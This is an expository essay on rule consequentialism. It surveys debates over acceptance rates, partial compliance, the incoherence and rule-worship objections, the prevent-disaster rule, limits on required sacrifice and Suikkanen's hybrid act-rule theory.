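Smith (2010), in *Measuring the Consequences of Rules*, proposes a third way of choosing the rate. She points out that a generation of teachers can influence how many people accept a code, for example by teaching it more harshly. They should therefore find the acceptance rate at which each code does the most good, and teach the code that does the most good at its own best rate. A code might do its most good at 75 per cent acceptance, and more good there than any rival could do at any rate. Pushing acceptance of that code higher would do more harm than good.

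Smith then raises a problem for her own proposal as well as for Hooker's and Ridge's. When less than 100 per cent of people accept a code, its value depends partly on what those who reject it do instead. They might follow a very similar code, pursue their own interests, or kill their creditors.

In her example, one of two people accepts a code and the other rejects it. Code M requires an act worth 100 units. Code N requires an act worth 90, which self-interest also recommends. Conventional morality recommends an act worth 10. The person who rejects the code loses 5 units through guilt, and another 25 through social disapproval if others can see that he has broken it.

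| What the person who rejects the code does | Code M | Code N |
|---|---|---|
| Follows self-interest | 100 + 90 − 30 = 160 | 90 + 90 − 5 = 175 |
| Follows conventional morality | 100 + 10 − 30 = 80 | 90 + 10 − 30 = 70 |

N is better if he follows self-interest, and M is better if he follows conventional morality. Smith sees no good reason to assume one over the other, and doubts that anyone could find out what people would do.

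The problem is smaller at Hooker's rate than at 50 per cent. If nine out of ten people accept the code and Smith's other figures stay the same, M beats N by 960 to 895 when the tenth person follows self-interest, and by 880 to 790 when he follows conventional morality. Different figures could still reverse the ranking, especially if those who reject the code are violent. A rule consequentialist can reply that the formula concerns expected value, so it needs only the probabilities of the different ways of rejecting a code. These probabilities are very hard to estimate, but so is almost everything else in the comparison. In *Measuring the Consequences of Rules*, a reply to Smith with the same main title, Yeo also denies that the problem is fatal.

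### Teaching a code to everyone

Tim Mulgan, Dale Miller and Timothy Miller avoid choosing an acceptance rate. They hold that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the code that would be best to teach everyone except people with serious cognitive or motivational deficits. Some pupils will accept the code, others will misunderstand it, and a few will end up with no morals. The value of teaching the code includes all these results.

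Timothy Miller (2016), in *Solving Rule-Consequentialism's Acceptance Rate Problem*, criticises the earlier versions for stipulating the same rate or rates for every code. This can mean evaluating a demanding code at a level of acceptance it would never reach. Suppose that teaching code P would persuade only 50 per cent of people, while teaching Q would persuade 90 per cent. The right comparison is then between their values at those rates, 20 for P and 95 for Q, so Q is much better. *Rule-Consequentialism's Assumptions* describes an extreme case in which a code seems ideal but nobody would accept it. A consequentialist could hardly regard it as the ideal code for that population.

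The teaching version also explains why the code needs rules about punishment, since teaching never succeeds with everyone. It also fits the common view that moral rules should be public, because the code would be taught to everyone.

The teaching version still needs an assumption about how much teaching there will be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that the teaching must succeed well enough to produce a good degree of cooperation and security. This is vague, but less arbitrary than an exact percentage. The teaching version also deals with part of Smith's problem, because we would predict what the unpersuaded do from how people respond to moral education instead of stipulating it.

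### When other people break the rules

All these versions judge a code by what would happen if people accepted or learned it, but you have to act among people who may not have. Suppose a river stays healthy if at least 90 per cent of the factories along it dispose of their waste elsewhere. The ideal code might forbid factory owners to discharge waste into the river. But if you own a factory and follow the code while nearly all the other owners discharge their waste, you will pay for cleaner disposal and the river will be just as polluted.

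Lyons objected in 1965 that requiring this sacrifice would be unfair. Douglas Portmore argued in 2017 that you would not even have sufficient reason to make it if it would neither influence the other owners nor do any other good. Rule consequentialism would then condemn you for not doing something you lack sufficient reason to do.

Hooker agrees that the requirement would be unfair, and he intends his qualification about free-riding to remove it. Derek Parfit, whose version of rule consequentialism Portmore was criticizing, replied that the rules must be the best ones across different rates of acceptance. Under one of these rules, people should not make sacrifices that do no good. This deals with the river, but the exception would not apply if your cleaner disposal would help even a single fish, because it would then do some good.

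Exceptions of this kind bring back the difficulty about Whiff and Poof. Smith imagines three factories on a river that becomes polluted if two or more of them discharge waste. Burning the waste is safe but expensive. Each owner follows the rule "burn your waste, unless burning it would do no good". If all three discharge, the river is polluted, yet all three have complied, because one owner switching to burning would not save it. All three also comply if two burn and one discharges, and then the river is healthy. Smith concludes that a code with such rules has no determinate expected value, even when everyone accepts it.

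This conclusion is too strong if there is evidence about which pattern is more likely. People brought up to burn their waste, and to blame those who don't, will probably expect one another to burn it. The healthy pattern may then be much more likely than the polluted one, and the code's expected value can reflect this. A compliance test ignores upbringing and blame, so it is harder to see where its probabilities would come from.

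Abelard Podgorski argued in 2018 that considering more rates of acceptance does not solve the underlying problem. Whether we assume 100 per cent acceptance, 90 per cent or an average of many rates, we judge an act partly by events in worlds that the act cannot bring about. Yoshimura notes that this objection challenges the relevance of consequences that never occur, not just the plausibility of the verdicts.

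Some acts harm a huge number of people, but each of them so slightly that nobody notices. Parfit thought the best explanation of why these acts are wrong appeals to what we do together, not to the separate effects of each act. If he is right, it makes sense to ask what would happen if we all accepted a rule against such acts. But his exception for useless sacrifices then has to distinguish restraint that does an imperceptible amount of good from restraint that does none.

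## Is it incoherent to keep a rule that does less good, and what if disaster threatens?

In 1956 Smart imagined that a friend, dying on a desert island, gets you to promise to give his fortune to a jockey club. After your rescue, you realise that a hospital could do more good with the money. If the ideal code requires people to keep promises of this kind, rule consequentialism forbids you to give the money to the hospital. Smart later asked why someone who recommends rules because he cares about human happiness should follow a rule when he knows that breaking it would do more good.

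The incoherence objection turns Smart's question into an argument:

1. Rule consequentialism has an overriding commitment to maximising the good.
2. It forbids some acts that would maximise the good.
3. A theory is incoherent if it forbids acts that its own overriding commitment requires.

Rule consequentialists have to accept the second premise, that their theory sometimes forbids the act that would do the most good, because otherwise it would agree with act consequentialism about every act. Hooker rejects the first premise, that rule consequentialism involves an overriding commitment to maximizing the good. He argues that people can accept the theory without having this commitment, and that the theory itself need not include it.

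*Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* describes a rule consequentialist called Sue, whose basic moral motive is to act in ways that are impartially defensible. She believes that following impartially justified rules is defensible in this way, and that rule consequentialism is the best account of which rules are impartially justified. An impartial justification makes no special appeal to your own interests, friends or country. Sue can give the money to the jockey club without going against her deepest aim, because that aim is not to maximise the good.

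The theory itself claims only that we should select rules by their consequences and that the selected rules determine which acts are wrong. Neither claim implies that each act must maximise the good. Similarly, a parliament can choose a speed limit because it will save lives, and a court can still convict a driver who broke it harmlessly on an empty road. The legal system does not contradict itself here, even if the conviction seems pointless.

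### The argument from reflective equilibrium

Hooker's reply to the charge of incoherence depends on how one argues for rule consequentialism. One could start from the premise that the point of morality is to produce the best consequences, and recommend the theory because people would do more good by accepting it than by accepting any other. Hooker grants that if this premise expresses an overriding commitment to the best consequences, it conflicts with the conclusion that you must sometimes do less good. The objection is therefore more serious for Brandt and Harsanyi, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among those who have argued from consequentialist premises, than for Hooker.

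This argument is also weak because non-consequentialists will reject its premise, and because a theory might be false even if accepting it would do the most good.

Hooker argues instead from reflective equilibrium, Rawls's term for the state we reach when we have adjusted our general principles and considered moral judgements until they fit together. We start with convictions we could hardly give up, such as that torturing people for fun is wrong, and look for a principle that explains why they are correct and justifies them impartially. Hooker thinks rule consequentialism does this better than its rivals.

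One rival is satisficing act consequentialism, which requires only that an act's results be good enough. Hooker adapts a counterexample from Mulgan in which you can press a button that saves 50 people from terrible pain or another that saves 49, and neither requires any sacrifice from you. Saving 49 would presumably be good enough, but most people would think it wrong to leave one more person in pain for no reason.

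W. D. Ross's pluralism is a stronger rival. Ross held that there are several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming people, with no deeper principle behind them. His theory fits our convictions about as well as Hooker's does, but it doesn't explain why these duties are the basic ones.

Act consequentialists could make their theory fit our moral convictions better by counting broken promises or killings as bad in themselves. Hooker objects that each added value is another unexplained assumption. If two theories fit our convictions equally well, he prefers the one that assumes less.

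This gives our existing convictions great authority, even though past societies were confident of many things that were false. Hooker replies that we are more certain that torture for fun is wrong than we could be of any theory that denied it. His reply is persuasive about torture, but people are much less certain about the jockey club. Dale Miller doubts that enough of our convictions would survive reflection for us to choose between theories.

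### Why follow the ideal code?

Card (2007) argues in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism* that Hooker's reply fails and that the theory still either collapses into act consequentialism or is inconsistent. One of his examples is a judge who could prevent a riot by convicting an innocent person. The ideal code may forbid judges to do this even on the rare occasions when it would do the most good.

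Rajczi, in *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism*, thinks Hooker has answered the usual version of the objection but offers another that does not depend on how one argues for the theory. Rule consequentialism ranks codes by how much good they would produce. This suggests that more good is always better, and it is natural to think we have more moral reason to do what produces more good. If so, we have more moral reason to give the money to the hospital than to the jockey club, and the theory requires the act we have less moral reason to do.

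Rajczi considers several replies to the charge of incoherence. Valuing equality as well as well-being doesn't help, since we would then have more reason to do whatever produces more equality. A rule consequentialist could start from the value of persons, which plausibly gives us reasons not to harm people or lie to them. But it is hard to see why valuing persons should mean following the rules that would do the most good if everyone accepted them. Parfit derived such rules from the Kantian principle that everyone ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally will to be universal laws. This gives us a reason to follow the rules, but it makes the theory's foundation Kantian rather than consequentialist.

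The remaining option is to say that we have decisive moral reason to do what the ideal code requires, and that nothing further explains this. This is coherent but unsatisfying, especially when most other people don't follow the code. Smart said that one might as well pick a man to play for Australia because all his brothers had been picked. Rajczi concludes that the missing explanation is a real weakness of the theory but doesn't refute it, because every moral theory has weaknesses and we have to compare them.

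Woodard (2022), in *Reasons for Rule Consequentialists*, suggests a way to make this problem less serious. Your reason to give the money to the jockey club can simply be that you promised, and the ideal code explains why promises give people reasons. You also have a separate reason to do good, which favours the hospital, but the promise can outweigh the extra good.

Rajczi could still ask why the ideal code should determine what reasons we have. Woodard admits that act consequentialists have a more appealing general view, on which every reason is a reason to make the world better. But they find it hard to explain why you should ever keep a promise when breaking it would make the world better. They can say that, from your point of view, your own broken promise is worse than somebody else's, but Woodard finds this very implausible.

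### Would torture be wrong whatever the facts?

The ideal code depends on facts about human nature and on how many people need help or can give it, so the code might be different if these facts were. David McNaughton, Piers Rawling, Berys Gaut and others object that some moral rules hold necessarily. It seems that torturing people for fun would be wrong even if some strange feature of human psychology meant that a code permitting it would have the best consequences.

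Rule consequentialists can accept that some rules depend on circumstances, as rules about property plausibly do, but this is harder for them to accept about torture. They could reply that the imagined case is too remote for us to trust our judgement. However, Hooker's argument relies on our confidence that torture is wrong, and many people are equally confident that it would be wrong in any circumstances. Mulgan argued in 2001 that implausible verdicts about merely possible worlds would also cast doubt on the theory's explanation of our duties in the actual world. He has since helped develop rule consequentialism.

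Arneson (2005) credits Hooker with unsettling the consensus against rule consequentialism, but objects that it makes the justification of moral rules depend on the wrong facts. Breaking somebody's arm for fun seems wrong because of what you do to her, not because of what would happen if people accepted a code that permitted it. A rule consequentialist can reply, using Woodard's distinction, that her pain is your reason not to break her arm, and the ideal code explains why it is a reason. This improves the theory's account of what you should be thinking about, but critics can say that her pain would matter even without the code.

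### Morality as a social practice

Susan Wolf and David Copp have defended rule consequentialism in another way. In a 2016 paper, Wolf describes morality as a loose, informal institution of rules, roles and penalties. She argues that you can think the point of this institution is to bring about the greatest good without making that the point of your own life. Similarly, you could think the point of a legal system is to make people safer and still give evidence that lets a dangerous man go free.

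Copp holds that morality's function is to enable the members of a society to live together with little conflict, meet their needs, pursue what they value and cooperate. On his view, the ideal code is the one that would serve this function best if it were widely accepted in the society. That code could differ from Hooker's, because a code that made one society peaceful and cooperative might do little for people elsewhere.

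Hooker accepts that morality is a practice with the function Copp describes, but thinks this idea needs an argument, since people with other moral theories will dispute it. He would argue that it fits our moral beliefs better than other accounts of morality do, so his defence again relies on reflective equilibrium. In *Rule-consequentialism's essence and rationale*, Hooker (2026) discusses the idea that morality is a social practice with a consequentialist purpose as one argument for rule consequentialism, alongside arguments from divine commands, consequentialism, contractualism and reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he still holds in that chapter that the idea has to pass the test of reflective equilibrium.

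### The prevent-disaster rule

Smart also accused rule utilitarians of worshipping rules, that is, of following them even when the results are obviously terrible. Suppose you can reach a nuclear power plant in time to prevent a catastrophe only by taking somebody's car without permission. A theory on which taking the car would be wrong is absurd.

Brandt and Hooker reply that the ideal code includes a rule requiring people to prevent disasters, even if they have to break other rules. A code with this rule would do more good than one without it, so the rule passes the theory's usual test and has not been added merely to avoid counterexamples.

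In one of Woodard's examples, you have promised to celebrate a friend's birthday, but you could do more good by breaking the promise.

| What breaking the promise would achieve | Act consequentialism | Rule consequentialism |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly more good than keeping it | Break it | Keep it |
| Considerably more good, by preventing a moderate harm | Break it | May be unclear |
| Saving somebody's life | Break it | Break it |

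The prevent-disaster rule doesn't turn rule consequentialism into act consequentialism, because the two theories still disagree in the first case. Hooker points out that if two outcomes differ only slightly, normally both are disasters or neither is. He allows for extremely rare exceptions, in which a slight difference decides whether there is a disaster.

The rule also does little damage to trust. The boy who mows your lawn will still mow it if he knows you would withhold his wages to save a life, because he knows this will hardly ever happen.

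### What counts as a disaster?

Hooker holds that it takes only a small disaster to justify breaking a small promise, a larger one to justify stealing, and a much larger one to justify seriously injuring an innocent person. In *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, Woollard (2022) shows why a single standard would not work. If one death always counted as a disaster, you would be allowed to cut off somebody's legs to save another person's life, but if it never counted, you would not be allowed to break a promise to save a life.

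Woollard therefore defines a disaster, relative to a particular rule and context, as an outcome that the ideal code would let people break that rule to avoid. This gives sensible verdicts, but you can't use this definition to find out when to break a rule, because you first have to work out which exceptions the ideal code would allow.

Woodard imagines a series of cases in which breaking the birthday promise would prevent a harm, from a tiny one in the first case to a disaster in the last. You have a reason to prevent the harm in every case. If the prevent-disaster rule supplied a separate reason, that reason would appear just when it became permissible to break the promise, which would be an odd coincidence. Woodard thinks it more plausible that the same reason gets stronger until it outweighs the promise. On his view, the rule only marks the cases in which it does. Accepting a general reason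 to prevent harm, or even to promote the good, does not make the theory collapse, because other reasons often outweigh it.

Leonard Kahn argued in 2013 that the line between disasters and other harms need not be vague. In his example, a demon will torture eight million Londoners for a year unless John lies to Harriet. John should obviously lie. But if we reduce the number of victims one at a time, it seems that at some point there will be too few for a disaster. Arneson asks why it is wrong to follow the code when the result is a disaster but not when it is nearly one. Kahn answers that there is a definite line, because an outcome is a disaster if letting everyone break the rule to prevent it would do more good than not letting them.

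Woollard replies that one Londoner facing a year of torture would be enough to justify the lie, so the puzzle needs a more serious wrong, such as cutting off Harriet's finger. She also points out that Kahn leaves out internalisation costs. People would find it very hard to learn a precise number of victims for every rule and situation, or to believe that one victim more or less could determine whether breaking a rule is justified. A precise speed limit is worth having because many people drive every day and the police have to treat them alike, but hardly anyone has to choose between cutting off a finger and letting many people be tortured. The best code is therefore probably vague. In the hard cases, it may be inappropriate to blame people whatever they do, although they should feel some regret.

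This is a good defence of vagueness, but it doesn't fully answer Arneson, who wants to know why we should accept a near disaster at all. A rule consequentialist can say that we accept near disasters, like smaller losses, because rules with too many exceptions do less good. The losses are also limited, since what counts as a disaster depends on the rule, so keeping a small promise never requires you to allow a great harm. The worst losses arise under the rules against killing and injuring people, and many people already believe we should accept large losses rather than break those rules.

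### How much must you sacrifice?

Starvation is a disaster, and most people in rich countries could prevent some of it by giving to charity. An unlimited duty to prevent disasters would require them to keep giving until they were poor themselves. Hooker therefore applies the same lifetime limit to the rule about preventing disasters as to the rule about helping others. He makes an exception when an extreme sacrifice is the only way to save a large part of humanity.

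Robert Noggle objected in 2009 that Hooker's limit on required sacrifice can have appalling results. In his example, Alice has already made all the sacrifices that morality requires of her when she sees a child drowning in a shallow pond. Saving the child would only muddy her clothes, but the limit seems to permit her to walk on.

Peter Unger's example of Bob suggests that the limit may also be too low. Bob is about to retire and has put nearly all his savings into a vintage Bugatti that he can't insure. A runaway trolley is heading for a child, and Bob can save the child only by diverting the trolley into the car. Most people think he must divert it, even though they don't think he must give his life savings to famine relief.

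Woollard solves this by separating two duties. One requires you to contribute regularly to people in continuing need, such as the victims of famine. The other requires you to make substantial sacrifices when you are personally involved in a crisis. Personal involvement depends on whether you are near the victim, have met her, or are the only person who can save her. Because the duties are separate, Alice's gifts to charity don't excuse her from saving the child. People already find these features of a crisis important, so a code that uses them would be fairly easy to learn. It would also not be too demanding, because most people rarely face such a crisis.

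This gives much better verdicts about Alice and Bob. It still limits sacrifice, since Woollard thinks someone who faces repeated emergencies may eventually say he has done enough. Act consequentialists will object that a distant child's life matters as much as a nearby one's. Woollard can agree, because she doesn't claim that distance matters in itself, only that a workable code needs some way to pick out the cases where people must make large sacrifices.

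### Combining act and rule consequentialism

Jussi Suikkanen proposes a hybrid theory meant to answer both the incoherence and rule-worship objections. As in act consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best outcome, but part of an outcome's value is relative to the person acting. Your acting from a virtue such as trustworthiness is good relative to you. The ideal code helps determine which traits are virtues. To count as one, a trait must do good in a society where other people have it too and be desirable in the world as it is.

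Suppose you owe wages to the boy who mowed your lawn. Paying him produces 10 units of good, and giving the money to somebody poorer produces 11. If acting from trustworthiness is worth 5 units relative to you, paying him is worth 15 relative to you, so it is right. If withholding his wages would save a life, the life would easily outweigh the 5 units. You never have to choose an outcome that is worse relative to you, so the incoherence disappears. You also have a reason to keep the rule that isn't rule worship.

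The theory's verdicts depend on how much virtue is worth. If it is worth almost nothing, the theory agrees with act consequentialism, and if it is worth a great deal, you must nearly always follow the ideal code. Suikkanen also wants the theory to forbid a surgeon from killing one person and using that person's organs to save five. If all lives count equally, the surgeon's virtue must then be worth more than four lives, while your trustworthiness must be worth less than one.

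Suikkanen replies that Hooker's theory leaves some weights open too, such as the priority it gives to the worst off, and that we can use reflective equilibrium to settle them. But Hooker can at least try to explain why the rule against killing is much stricter than the rule about promises. People would be afraid to see a doctor if surgeons could kill patients for their organs, but they can rely on promises even if others will break a promise to save a life.
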